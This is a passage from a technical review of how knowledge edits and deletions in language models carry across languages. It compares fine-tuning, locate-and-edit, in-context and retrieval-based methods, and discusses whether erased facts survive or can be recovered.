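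MEND's scores are also hard to interpret. On Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, its English edits had an F1 of 56.57 on the edited questions, but none of the 1,037 replies matched the target answer exactly. A consistent extra or missing token could produce this pattern, and exact match would then be a poor measure of whether the edits worked. The F1 scores show no clear propagation from English to Chinese either. On Chinese paraphrases, MEND scored 20.66 after English edits, close to the score for fine-tuning, and 47.04 after Chinese edits. Wang and colleagues did not report results for MEND trained on paired languages, the change that had helped so much on multilingual BERT.

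### Training GPT-4o-mini on fictional facts

Fine-tuning can write facts into a model very reliably when the training runs long enough. In *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) invented 100 facts about the future, such as that people in 2048 track their health with "genetic analytics", and translated them into 16 other languages. Before training, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered at most 2 per cent of the questions correctly in any language. After 12 epochs (complete passes through the data) of training on the English facts, it answered 97 per cent of reworded questions correctly in English but only 19 per cent in Zulu.

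The model's weak Zulu explains only part of that gap. Before fine-tuning, it correctly answered 84 per cent of a set of simple common-sense questions in Zulu. Direct training in low-resource languages such as Zulu raised its accuracy on the invented facts to around 80 per cent, where it levelled off. Training in English therefore produced only about a quarter of the accuracy that direct training in such a language can.

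The 19 per cent may also overstate how many facts transferred between languages. Of the 100 answers, 24 are years, which need little or no translation, and nine of those are 2040. A model that had learned only to answer "2040" whenever someone asked for a date would score 9 per cent. The near-zero scores before training are therefore not a reliable baseline for the trained model.

Zulu was an especially hard case. Wang, Tang and colleagues found that new facts spread more readily to high-resource languages and among Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. In another test, they trained the model on one answer in English and a conflicting answer in Turkmen, then asked the question in Danish. The replies matched the English answer 90 per cent of the time. Most of the English facts must therefore have reached Danish, unless that percentage leaves out replies that matched neither answer.

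They repeated the experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, using rank-32 LoRA, and found the same advantage for high-resource languages. *Assistant Professor Zhaoya Gong Publishes in PNAS* (2025), Peking University Shenzhen Graduate School's announcement of the published study, adds that facts spread more easily between languages that share more neurons. This is a correlation, and related languages may share both neurons and vocabulary, so shared vocabulary could explain the effect.

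Teaching a model an invented fact differs from editing a known one because the model has no old answer to replace. In Chinese, the medieval edit has to replace 庄园经济, which the model may have learned from Chinese text. Wang, Tang and colleagues did train models to replace known answers, using false statements such as that water turns to steam when it freezes. After one epoch, GPT-4o-mini still answered about 40 per cent of these common-sense questions correctly in English, but only about 5 per cent in Turkmen. The models appear to have been trained and tested in the same language each time, so the results show how easily old answers are replaced within a language, not whether an English correction removes them in Turkmen.

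### Removing facts from Persian training data

A model that knows a fact in both English and Persian may have learned it separately from text in each language. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested this with an English model of 572 million parameters. They continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, with some English mixed in to preserve what it already knew, then repeated the process with chosen facts removed from the Persian text.

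The test covers 500 facts. For each one, the model ranks the correct answer against four plausible alternatives, so random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The last two columns divide the Persian results by whether the model got the same fact right in English.

| Persian training text | English accuracy | Persian accuracy | Persian, if right in English | Persian, if wrong in English |
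|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 52.6% | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 52.8% | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Without sentences naming the subject | 51.6% | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Random sentences removed | 54.2% | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

Removing every sentence that named the subject cut the score on facts known in English from 59.7 to 39.9 per cent. Removing a similar amount of random text had no such effect, so the model's Persian answers must have depended partly on Persian text about those subjects. Deleting only the sentences that named both subject and answer was not enough, probably because the model could still learn the connection from neighbouring sentences.

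Some English knowledge did cross over, because 39.9 per cent is well above the 27.5 per cent for a model with no Persian training. If facts that didn't transfer scored at that lower rate, about 17 per cent of the facts the model got right in English became available in Persian:

$$\frac{39.9 - 27.5}{100 - 27.5} \approx 0.17$$

This correction is rough because some correct English answers were lucky guesses, so the share of facts the model really knew may be somewhat higher.

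Facts about subjects that appeared often in English transferred better. For Persian-related subjects, which had a median of 284 mentions in the English data compared with 196,000 for the others, the model did no better than its untrained baseline. Familiarity with a name in Persian did not help. When Oji and colleagues replaced the deleted sentences with neutral ones containing the subject's name, accuracy in Persian fell further, from 32.4 to 28.0 per cent. They suggest that the repeated sentences may have given the model a shallow, separate representation of the name.

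The experiment's model learned the English facts before it learned Persian, whereas an engineer edits a model already trained on both languages. The experiment's model is also far smaller than GPT-4o-mini, and English and Persian use different scripts. But the experiment gives one reason an old answer could survive an English edit, which is that the model may have gained some of its Persian knowledge from Persian text.

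### Fine-tuning compared with locate-and-edit methods

Fine-tuning can work at least as well as MEMIT in the language of the edit. Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini answered 97 per cent of the reworded English questions correctly, while MEMIT's best exact-match score on English paraphrases in Bi-ZsRE was 82 per cent. But the tests were very different. GPT-4o-mini is a stronger model and had no old answers to replace, and Wang, Tang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each reply had the right meaning.

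When tested in Chinese, MEMIT's English edits achieved 13 to 30 per cent of the score of Chinese edits. The equivalent figure for English fine-tuning tested in Zulu is about 24 per cent, although Zulu makes up only 0.0025 per cent of the web text that Wang, Tang and colleagues used to classify languages, compared with 4.8 per cent for Chinese. Fine-tuned facts generally reached high-resource languages more easily, so they may well transfer better to Chinese than MEMIT's edits do. However, the models and tests differ too much to attribute any such advantage to fine-tuning itself.

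MEMIT appears to change fewer unrelated answers than fine-tuning does. In Bi-ZsRE, constrained fine-tuning changed far more unrelated answers than MEMIT and wrote far fewer facts into the model. But those results came from default settings, and the GPT-4o-mini experiments on transfer did not measure this damage, so it is still unclear how many unrelated answers fine-tuning changes when it works.

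Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) made a closer comparison with DocTER, a benchmark of false facts presented in realistic news articles. They applied full fine-tuning and MEMIT to the same facts and included 1,000 cross-lingual test cases in English and Chinese. MEMIT needs a program to extract each fact from the article first, while fine-tuning can use either the extracted fact or the full text, so the two methods get the same information only when both use extracted facts. The researchers found that, in general, methods with an external memory do better, but this does not show how fine-tuning and MEMIT, which both change the model's weights, compare with each other.

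Llama-3.1-8B would be a good model for directly comparing fine-tuning with editing methods such as ROME. Wang, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned it on fictional facts, and Verma and colleagues edited it with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Both studies included Chinese, but the first measured correct replies about new facts, while the second measured the balance between new and old answers. For a fair test, researchers would use the same existing facts for fine-tuning and editing, tune each method until it worked equally well in English, and then ask the questions in Chinese.

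## Supplying the new fact in the prompt, and training models to apply it

An engineer can avoid the mismatch between English and Chinese weight changes by leaving the weights unchanged and adding the new fact to the prompt with each question. The model then matches the English statement to the Chinese question and answers in Chinese. Most methods that work this way carry edits across languages much better than ROME or MEMIT, but the original fact stays in the model.

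### The new fact in the prompt

IKE (in-context knowledge editing), a method from 2023, combines the new fact with worked examples of how to use it. In the notation of *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model receives

$$P^* = P + \langle d_1, d_2, \dots, d_n \rangle$$

where $P$ is the base prompt and each $d_i$ is an example that a retriever selects from a pool. For the medieval edit, the model would see 16 examples in English, then the English statement that the main economic form was industrial manufacturing, then the question in Chinese. The engineer has to send all of this again with every question.

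The table compares IKE with MEMIT in Bi-ZsRE, the English–Chinese benchmark. All the edits are in English and all the scores are exact match.

| Model | Chinese paraphrases, IKE | Chinese paraphrases, MEMIT | Unrelated Chinese answers, IKE | Unrelated Chinese answers, MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-7B | 69.72% | 6.75% | 6.75% | 91.51% |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 77.72% | 3.95% | 4.63% | 93.54% |
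| Baichuan-7B | 98.65% | 2.51% | 15.72% | 95.56% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 95.85% | 11.09% | 47.44% | 95.08% |

On Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, IKE scores almost 20 times as high as MEMIT on Chinese paraphrases. The language of the edit hardly matters on Baichuan2-7B, where IKE scores about 96 per cent on Chinese paraphrases and 70 per cent on English ones whether the edit is in English or Chinese. The model can also reason from a fact in its prompt. With English edits on Baichuan2-7B, IKE scores 42.43 per cent on Chinese portability questions, compared with 0.58 per cent for MEMIT.

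IKE harms locality because it puts the new fact and the examples in front of unrelated questions too. Exact match probably exaggerates the damage. On Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, the F1 score for unrelated Chinese answers was 41.59, so many replies kept some of their original wording. *Learning to Edit* (2024) reports that an editing prompt can change a model's replies slightly, often only in phrasing. Removing the prompt also ends the disturbance, whereas damage from a weight change remains.

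Durrani and colleagues report that simple in-context editing worked reasonably well across the 53 languages of BMIKE-53, though success varied a good deal and was lower for distant and low-resource languages. Some languages also need more tokens to state the same fact, which leaves less room in the prompt.

### A store of edits

A company with thousands of edits cannot put them all in every prompt. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) introduced SERAC, which stores the edits as text outside the model. A classifier estimates whether a question falls within a stored edit's scope. If it does, a second network, called the counterfactual model, answers using that edit. Otherwise, the original model answers. Engineers train the two added networks separately. They train the classifier on matching and non-matching pairs of edits and questions, and the counterfactual model on edits with the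 answers they should produce.

SERAC can fail in two ways on a Chinese question about an English edit. Its classifier may miss the match, so that the original model replies 庄园经济, or its counterfactual model may be unable to answer in Chinese. *Retrieval-augmented Multilingual Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Haddow and Birch, 2023) tested SERAC on LLaMA2-7B with both networks trained only in the language of the edit. English edits succeeded on 91.25 per cent of English questions and on none in the other 11 languages. An external store therefore carries edits across languages only if the parts that read it are multilingual.

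Their own method, ReMaKE, uses a multilingual retriever, which they trained on 10,000 English examples and translations of them into 11 other languages. For a question $x$, it scores every stored fact $k_i$ and takes the best one, $k_{i^*}$. A classifier $f$ then determines whether the two are related:

$$R(x) = \begin{cases} k_{i^*} & \text{if } f(x, k_{i^*}) = 1 \\ \text{nothing} & \text{if } f(x, k_{i^*}) = 0 \end{cases}$$

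ReMaKE adds a fact to the prompt if the retriever returns one, and otherwise passes the question to the model unchanged. The table gives LLaMA2-7B's exact-match scores on the edited questions after edits in English.

| Method | English | German | Russian | Thai | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 68.91% | 16.02% | 0.13% | 0.13% | 1.21% |
| IKE | 100.00% | 51.49% | 3.86% | 3.18% | 6.36% |
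| ReMaKE, no examples | 96.37% | 64.87% | 27.73% | 5.92% | 25.44% |
| ReMaKE, examples in one language | 100.00% | 57.87% | 19.78% | 5.65% | 17.63% |
| ReMaKE, bilingual examples | 100.00% | 81.70% | 62.58% | 32.44% | 54.78% |

IKE's 6.36 per cent in Chinese seems inconsistent with its 77.72 per cent in Bi-ZsRE, since both tests draw on the same Chinese questions and use 16 examples. The scores probably differ because the tests used different models. Bi-ZsRE used Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a version of LLaMA2-7B with a larger Chinese vocabulary and further training on Chinese text. The lower score comes from plain LLaMA2-7B, which can read the English fact but struggles to produce the Chinese answer. The effect of the examples also suggests this difficulty. Examples that show the same statement in both languages give more than three times the Chinese score of examples in one language, although the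 stored fact is the same. Monolingual examples do worse than none, perhaps because they encourage the model to answer in English.

ReMaKE left 93.94 per cent of unrelated Chinese answers unchanged, compared with 0.96 per cent for IKE, but it preserved a much smaller share on the stricter Multi-CounterFact test.

Jiang and colleagues designed CLICKER (2026) to deal with this. They trained its retriever to choose between the stored facts and a special "null" entry, which should rank first when no edit applies. CLICKER builds a prompt only if a stored fact ranks first and passes a similarity threshold. The prompt includes 16 bilingual examples and a final instruction to translate the reply into the language of the question. With English edits to GPT-4o-mini, CLICKER's reliability averaged 94.50 per cent across German, French, Japanese and Chinese, against 84.63 per cent for ReMaKE and 21.50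 per cent for IKE. Its locality was 99.33 per cent. On Qwen2.5-7B, CLICKER's average reliability was only 2.5 points above ReMaKE's, so the main gain there was in locality.

The locality figure may be somewhat too high, because Jiang and colleagues trained the retriever on unrelated questions from the same dataset and removed test questions whose concepts appeared in the store. They also tested only 200 items.

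Retrieval can fail in other ways when edits are in several languages. Khandelwal, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing*, stored edits in eight languages and asked questions that need several steps of reasoning. ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning all stayed below 5 per cent accuracy. In a check of 30 samples, a retrieval method called MeLLo-CL answered 63.3 per cent correctly for English edits but only 33.3 per cent for Hindi ones. In 60 per cent of the Hindi cases, the system retrieved the wrong fact and then failed to reject it as irrelevant. Another retriever relied on overlapping words, so for a question about the head of state of the USA it retrieved a fact about the head of state of Mongolia.

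### Learning to apply an edit

Models don't always make good use of a fact in the prompt, so instruction-tuned editing methods train them to do so. LTE, the method in *Learning to Edit*, fine-tunes a model on 60,000 constructed examples that teach it to answer questions in line with a stated edit, according to *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025). The new fact still has to be in the prompt, and when there are many edits, a retriever fetches it from a store. On LLaMA2-Chat-7B, LTE improved on SERAC by 21.37 per cent and did much better than beginning the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact.

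Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Edit Once, Update Everywhere*, extended LTE across languages with X-KDE. In the first of its two stages, the model trains on English edits paired with Chinese questions and answers, Chinese edits paired with English ones, and pairs in a single language. Some questions fall outside the edit's scope, so the model is also trained to ignore edits that don't apply. The paper's itemised counts add up to 288,000 examples, but its text gives the total as 388,000.

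After this stage, the model may still answer a Chinese question in English. The second stage therefore shows it pairs of replies, a correct one in the target language, $y_w$, and a flawed one, $y_l$. For the medieval edit, these might be 工业制造 and "industrial manufacturing". Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda L_{\text{OR}}, \qquad L_{\text{OR}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

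where $\text{odds}(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)/(1 - P(y \mid x))$, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\lambda$ is a weight. The first term rewards giving the correct answer, as in stage one. The second falls as the correct reply becomes more likely relative to the flawed one.

The table gives F1 scores on the edited questions after English edits to LLaMA2-Chat-7B.

| Method | German | Russian | Thai | Chinese |
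|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 64.82 | 44.54 | 36.40 | 52.05 |
| IKE | 80.61 | 67.62 | 54.38 | 67.83 |
| LTE | 81.71 | 72.02 | 62.04 | 76.93 |
| X-KDE | 87.43 | 89.32 | 89.66 | 93.07 |

The floor on this test appears to be high. ROME's English edits scored 49.94 in Chinese and 35.44 in Thai, so MEMIT's scores in those languages show little or no propagation. If the Chinese floor is about 50, LTE closes a little over half of the gap to a perfect score, and X-KDE closes over 85 per cent of it. The training data that Wu, Ding and colleagues describe are only in English and Chinese, yet X-KDE's gains over LTE extend to Russian and Thai. The model seems to have learned a general skill of answering in one language from a fact stated in another. Portability, which measures reasoning from the new fact, did not improve in the same way, averaging 60.73 for X-KDE and 62.04 for LTE across the 12 languages.

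Most of X-KDE's advantage comes from the first stage, which raised the average score on Bi-ZsRE after English edits from 62.41 to 88.05. The second stage raised it to 91.04. Without the cross-lingual examples, the scores were identical to those reported for LTE, so the researchers' version of LTE was probably the same training without parallel data. Parallel data also made the largest difference for hypernetworks such as MEND.

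The first study of knowledge editing in Arabic, from 2025, supports this. It tested ROME, MEMIT, plain in-context editing and LTE on Llama-2-7B-chat, using Arabic translations of ZsRE and CounterFact. Edits made with ROME and MEMIT, which change the model's weights, transferred poorly between languages, while instruction tuning gave more robust results. Training LTE on Arabic and English together improved both the edits and their transfer. Citing the same study, Durrani and colleagues add that English edits generally transfer better than Arabic ones.

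### Propagation without deletion

We cannot tell from these methods' success across languages whether the old fact is gone. CLICKER, for example, works on GPT-4o-mini, a closed model whose weights Jiang and colleagues could not change. By Deeb and Roger's criterion, it removes nothing, even if the model answers every Chinese question with 工业制造.

The old answer can therefore come back if an engineer omits the prompt, loses the store or gives someone the weights without it. A retrieval failure can also bring it back for a single question. In Khandelwal and colleagues' system, the model relies on its internal knowledge whenever no stored edit is similar enough to the question. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (2024) points out that a fact stated in the prompt can conflict with what the model learned in training, so the model may not follow it.

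A store could also hold refusals instead of new answers. A multilingual retriever might then stop the model from mentioning the manorial economy in dozens of languages. This would meet Li and colleagues' weaker condition for unlearning, but it would suppress the fact without removing it.

Instruction tuning does change the weights, but it happens before anyone chooses a fact to edit, so a model trained with X-KDE has the same weights whether or not its store later contains the medieval edit. Wu, Ding and colleagues write that their method helps the model "internalize" edited knowledge, but they also describe X-KDE and LTE as keeping edits in external memory. Half of the training examples contain no stated edit, presumably so that the model keeps giving its usual answers when there isn't one. The training can still affect other abilities. On LLaMA2-Chat-7B, it lowered a score for English common-sense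 questions from 64.21 to 59.46 and raised one for general-knowledge questions from 19.39 to 29.36. It might also weaken a particular old fact, but only by accident.

The table sets these methods beside those that write the new fact into the weights.

| Family | Does the new answer reach other languages? | Does the method aim to change the stored fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Locate-and-edit (ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PMET) | Weakly, and best between close languages such as English and German | Yes |
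| Fine-tuning on the new fact | Partly, and best into high-resource languages | Yes |
| Hypernetworks (KnowledgeEditor, MEND) | Weakly for facts after English-only training; well on multilingual BERT after parallel training | Yes |
| In-context editing (IKE) | Often, if the model is good at the target language | No |
| Memory retrievers (SERAC, ReMaKE, CLICKER) | Hardly at all with SERAC; often with ReMaKE and CLICKER | No |
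| Instruction-tuned editors (LTE, X-KDE) | Partly with LTE; mostly with X-KDE | No, the weights change only to teach the skill of applying edits |

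## From failed edits to failed deletion: the argument and other explanations

If an English edit doesn't reach Chinese, it seems reasonable to expect that an English deletion won't either. The argument has three steps:

1. After an edit in English, the model still gives its old answer in Chinese.
2. The route from the Chinese question to the Chinese answer therefore does not depend on the changed weights in the way the edit needed.
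3. A deletion that changes the weights in the same way would therefore leave the fact available in Chinese.

### Testing each step

Step 1 is about the old answer, but most benchmarks count only new ones. Step 1 also requires the model to have had a correct Chinese answer before the edit, and often it had none. Ifergan and colleagues found that when BLOOM-7B, a multilingual model from 2022, could state a fact correctly in one language, it could do so in a language with a different script only 36 per cent of the time. The best support for step 1 is the AlphaEdit results for Llama-3.1-8B, in which English edits barely changed the ratio of new to old answers in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. Even this evidence is indirect, because the ratio can stay the same while both probabilities fall.

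Step 2 is easy to overstate because a failed edit shows only that one particular change didn't alter the Chinese answers. It leaves open whether the model uses the same weights to produce them. Chinese questions pass through the edited matrix, but ROME's change affects them only to the extent that their keys resemble the English key. A cruder change to the same matrix, such as setting every entry to zero, would affect all languages.

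For deletions made with ROME, step 3 has better support than the other two. Suppose an engineer uses ROME to make "manorial economy" unlikely instead of making "industrial manufacturing" likely. The search then produces a different residual, $r_{\text{del}}$, but the keys stay the same. The output for the Chinese question becomes

$$\hat{W}k_2 = Wk_2 + \alpha\, r_{\text{del}}$$

with the same $\alpha$ as for an ordinary edit. Since Verma and colleagues found an average $\alpha$ of 0.025 for Hindi, only about 2.5 per cent of an erasing change would reach the average Hindi question, whatever the change was meant to do. This reasoning does not extend to unlearning methods that train many layers at once.

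### Writing an answer and erasing one

Step 3 also assumes that erasing an answer is as hard to carry across languages as writing one. With $a$ for the new answer and $y$ for the old one, the two objectives are

$$\text{writing:}\ \max_\theta\, \log P_\theta(a \mid q) \qquad\qquad \text{erasing:}\ \min_\theta\, \log P_\theta(y \mid q)$$

For the medieval edit to work in Chinese, a change must make 工业制造 more probable than every alternative. Many different changes could erase the old answer, because that only requires disrupting recall.

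Suppose that, before any edit, the model gives 庄园经济 ("manorial economy", the old answer) a probability of 60 per cent, 农业 ("farming") 20 per cent and 工业制造 ("industrial manufacturing", the new answer) 0.1 per cent. The model stops giving the old answer once that answer's probability relative to "farming" falls by a factor of just over three. For the new answer to overtake the old one, the ratio between them has to change by a factor of more than 600. AlphaEdit's average shift in the distant languages, a factor of 1.2 to 1.3, would be too small for either. Its average shift in German, a factor of about 100, would be enough to stop the model giving the old answer if the whole shift came from that answer becoming less likely, but not enough for the new answer to overtake it.

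Erasing also has no natural stopping point. The training signal for a one-token answer with probability $p$ is again proportional to $1-p$, but erasing lowers $p$, so the signal grows instead of fading and stays near its maximum even after the answer is gone. *Gradient ascent*, a simple unlearning method, works this way. When Li and colleagues applied it to Llama2-7B, the model's replies no longer shared any words with the correct answers, even on questions it was supposed to keep answering. A deletion might therefore spread further than an edit but do more damage.

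Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, compared the two objectives using the same editors. They took facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME or MEMIT either to lower the probability of the true answer or to write a false one. They then tried to recover the true answer with two attacks. One used the logit lens to collect likely words from the model's intermediate layers, and the other sampled replies to reworded questions. An attack succeeded if the true answer was among 20 candidates.

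| Editor and dataset | Intermediate layers, after erasing | Intermediate layers, after writing | Reworded questions, after erasing | Reworded questions, after writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, CounterFact | 22.15% | 99.20% | 22.83% | 20.10% |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 39.18% | 98.60% | 34.07% | 36.38% |
| ROME, ZsRE | 41.41% | 20.68% | 15.64% | 10.35% |
| MEMIT, ZsRE | 42.51% | 89.65% | 22.18% | 32.60% |

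In three of the four settings, writing a false answer left the true one much easier to find in the intermediate layers. If overwriting fails to delete a fact, that is therefore only weak evidence about whether direct erasure would work.

Rewording is closer to asking in another language, since neither requires access to the weights. Against rewording, erasing had no consistent advantage over writing. It left fewer answers recoverable with MEMIT but more with ROME. The CounterFact differences are only two or three points on 587 facts, so they could be due to chance.

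The damage to neighbouring facts, which share the deleted fact's relation and true answer, doesn't follow the expected pattern either. Patil and colleagues found that with ROME, accuracy on these facts fell 8.74 points after erasing and 9.60 after writing. With MEMIT, it fell 3.29 points after erasing and 2.05 after writing. Across these four results, the more an operation damaged neighbouring facts, the fewer answers the rewording attack recovered. How strongly an editor changes the model may therefore matter more than whether it writes or erases. When Patil and colleagues made the edits more aggressive, fewer answers leaked through reworded questions, but the loss on neighbouring facts rose to 27.8 points.

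### Three explanations for a surviving answer

Even if the model still gives the old answer in Chinese after an edit made in English, there are at least three possible reasons, and they have different implications for deletion.

| Explanation | Why the English edit misses Chinese | What an English deletion would do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate records | The edit changes only the English record. | It would leave the Chinese record intact. |
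| Shared record, language-specific readout | The edit changes steps that produce the English answer. | It would remove the fact in both languages if it reached the shared record, and only in English if it disabled the English readout. |
| Override | The edit adds a signal that outweighs the old fact, and Chinese questions barely trigger it. | If made in the same way, it would only suppress the fact, even in English. |

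The argument from failed edits is strongest if the model stores a fact separately for each language. If the languages share one record, the result of a deletion depends on where it acts, and a failed edit at one layer is weak evidence about a deletion at another. If edits override the original fact without removing it, deletion has already failed in English, and the Chinese answer is only one way to detect that failure.

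Override can also occur with either kind of storage, because it describes what an edit does rather than where the model keeps its facts. There are also intermediate cases. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning*, a 2026 study, predicts that a model will forget unevenly across languages whose representations partly overlap. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes the result as success in the source language with traces left in other languages.

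Under all three explanations, a Chinese answer can survive an English edit, so that result alone isn't enough to choose between them. It would help more to test whether the model uses the same internal representation of a fact across languages, and whether the old answer can still be recovered in English.

### How much languages share

Ifergan and colleagues measured sharing by editing 500 known facts in each language to false answers and seeing where else the false answers appeared. For a pair of languages $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, they compared two proportions:

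$$C = P(\text{correct in } \ell_2 \mid \text{correct in } \ell_1), \qquad S = P(\text{false answer in } \ell_2 \mid \text{edit worked in } \ell_1)$$

$C$ measures consistency before any edit, and $S$ is meant to measure how often the languages share a representation. For BLOOM, across languages with different scripts, $C$ averaged 36 per cent and $S$ only 8.4 per cent. For Mistral-7B, across languages with the same script, $C$ averaged 54.7 per cent and $S$ 37.6 per cent. The two measures can also rank groups of languages differently. Languages written in Cyrillic were more consistent with Latin-script languages than with one another, but edits transferred better among the Cyrillic languages than between the two scripts. A model can therefore give the same fact in two languages without an edit in one changing its answer in the other.

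The low values of $S$ overstate the separation, however. The denominator includes facts that the model never knew in the second language. If only facts known in both languages could transfer, the share that did so would be

$$\frac{8.4}{36} \approx 23\% \ \text{ for BLOOM across scripts}, \qquad \frac{37.6}{54.7} \approx 69\% \ \text{ for Mistral within a script}$$

These figures are rough because an edit might also introduce an answer where the model had none. As with MLaKE, names spelled the same way in several languages could explain part of the advantage within a script.

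Extra training in a second language didn't close the gap. In Hebrew-Mistral-7B, a version of Mistral with further training in Hebrew and English, edits usually worked in the language they were made in (90 per cent in Hebrew and 83 per cent in English). But only 6 per cent of successful English edits carried over to Hebrew, and 10 per cent of successful Hebrew edits carried over to English.

Ifergan and colleagues found very similar patterns with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.87 between methods, so the patterns are less likely to be an artifact of one editor. But all three methods changed mainly the middle layers, and the researchers acknowledge that other pathways might transfer differently. If edits work by overriding the original fact, a low $S$ shows only that the override didn't transfer between languages, which could still share the original fact.

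A more direct approach is to study how an unedited model recalls a fact. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, copied the internal state at the last token of an English prompt into the same layer of a run in another language. For example, they could take the state from "France's capital is" and insert it into "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is"). At certain layers, the model then often answered "Berlin", with the English spelling. The subject came from the Spanish sentence, while the relation and the output language came from the English one. An instruction formed in English could therefore extract an answer from a subject processed in Spanish.

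Another test kept the subject the same but changed the relation. When the researchers inserted the state from "France's capital is" into a Spanish question about France's official language, the model often answered "París". The copied state already specified the relation but not yet the language of the answer. This happened in XGLM and EuroLLM, where the relation reached the last token before the output language did. In mT5, which has a different architecture, both arrived at about the same time.

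These results favour a shared record with a language-specific readout over fully separate records. But they cover only successful recall, because Fierro and colleagues used only facts that the models answered correctly and left out languages with too few of them. For EuroLLM, this left 2,332 facts in English but only 42 in Japanese. The copied state also always came from English, so the experiments don't show that any two languages can exchange subjects and instructions equally well.

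XGLM and EuroLLM extracted the answer mainly through attention layers in English, but mainly through MLP layers in most other languages. Fierro and colleagues conclude that editing methods should target the later MLP layers as well as the early ones. For deletion, these findings imply that changing an early, shared representation could affect other languages too, while changing how the model extracts the answer in English would not. Two unlearning studies are consistent with this. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) reports wider forgetting when the change targets language-agnostic layers. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning acted mainly in later layers and left the shared ones largely intact.

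Translation also provides evidence for sharing. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that language models translate by converting a sentence into features shared across languages, then generating the target sentence from those features. If so, a model's skill in each language should predict how well it translates between them, without an extra term for the particular pair. For Llama-3.1-8B, scores on a multilingual knowledge test explained 73.9 per cent of the variation in translation quality across 18 languages. Adding an interaction between the two languages raised this only to 74.1 per cent.

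Average translation quality varied 9.3 times as much across target languages as across source languages. Brinton and colleagues suggest that extracting meaning may be easier for models than producing fluent text, although the scoring method could also explain the difference. The first explanation would fit a representation of meaning that is shared across languages but poorly converted into text in some of them. But sharing meaning across languages doesn't guarantee a shared store of facts. In translation, the prompt supplies the content, whereas a factual question requires the model to retrieve it from its weights.

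### Old facts underneath edits

If an edit overrides a fact, it should be possible to remove the edit and get the old answer back. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, did this without knowing which fact had changed or having a copy of the original matrix. They split the edited matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size:

$$W' = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

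Here the $\sigma_i$ are the sizes of the pieces, from largest to smallest, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ give their directions. A ROME edit has to be strong enough to dominate the model's answer, so they expected to find it among the largest pieces. They dropped the first $k$ pieces and kept the rest. In GPT2-XL, the largest piece alone pointed in almost the same direction as the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

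With the best choice of $k$, the model returned to its original next-token prediction for about 94 per cent of edits in GPT2-XL, 80 per cent in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and 63 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. Before the intervention, almost none of the predictions matched the original. The method was better at removing the new answer than at restoring the old one. The main tests involved one edit at a time. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) later reported reversing chosen edits, one or 50 at a time, in models with 100 edited facts.

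Recovery is less surprising given that ROME's rank-one change leaves most of what the matrix contained, and all of the other layers, intact.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for a mechanism common to many edits. They trained a single mask on 3,000 edits, setting some of the edited layer's weights to zero to make the old answers more likely than the new ones. They then applied the mask to edits of other facts to test, as Deeb and Roger's retraining attack does, whether an intervention learned on some facts brings back others.

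| Editor and model | Weights set to zero | Old answer more likely than new | Same top prediction as before editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The last two columns show results for edits not used to train the mask. The mask cannot have learned those answers, so the models must still have contained much of the information needed to produce them. According to Holmov and colleagues, an edit writes an unusually strong signal, and later layers attend to it so heavily that they no longer retrieve the original fact. When the researchers applied the mask before editing, the success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent.

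This mechanism might help explain the failures across languages. Fierro and colleagues found that attention dominates extraction in English but MLP layers do more of it in most other languages, so an edit that works by capturing attention could be less effective outside English. Nobody has tested this link. The two studies used different models, and Holmov and colleagues edited and tested facts only in English.

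Changing the context alone can bring back the old answer. In an example from *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025), an edited Llama 3 8B model reverted to its original answer about the US president when the prompt also contained the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" The old fact was still accessible in English after the edit, so the old answer could survive in Chinese even if the model had not stored the fact separately for Chinese.

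### Editors used as erasers

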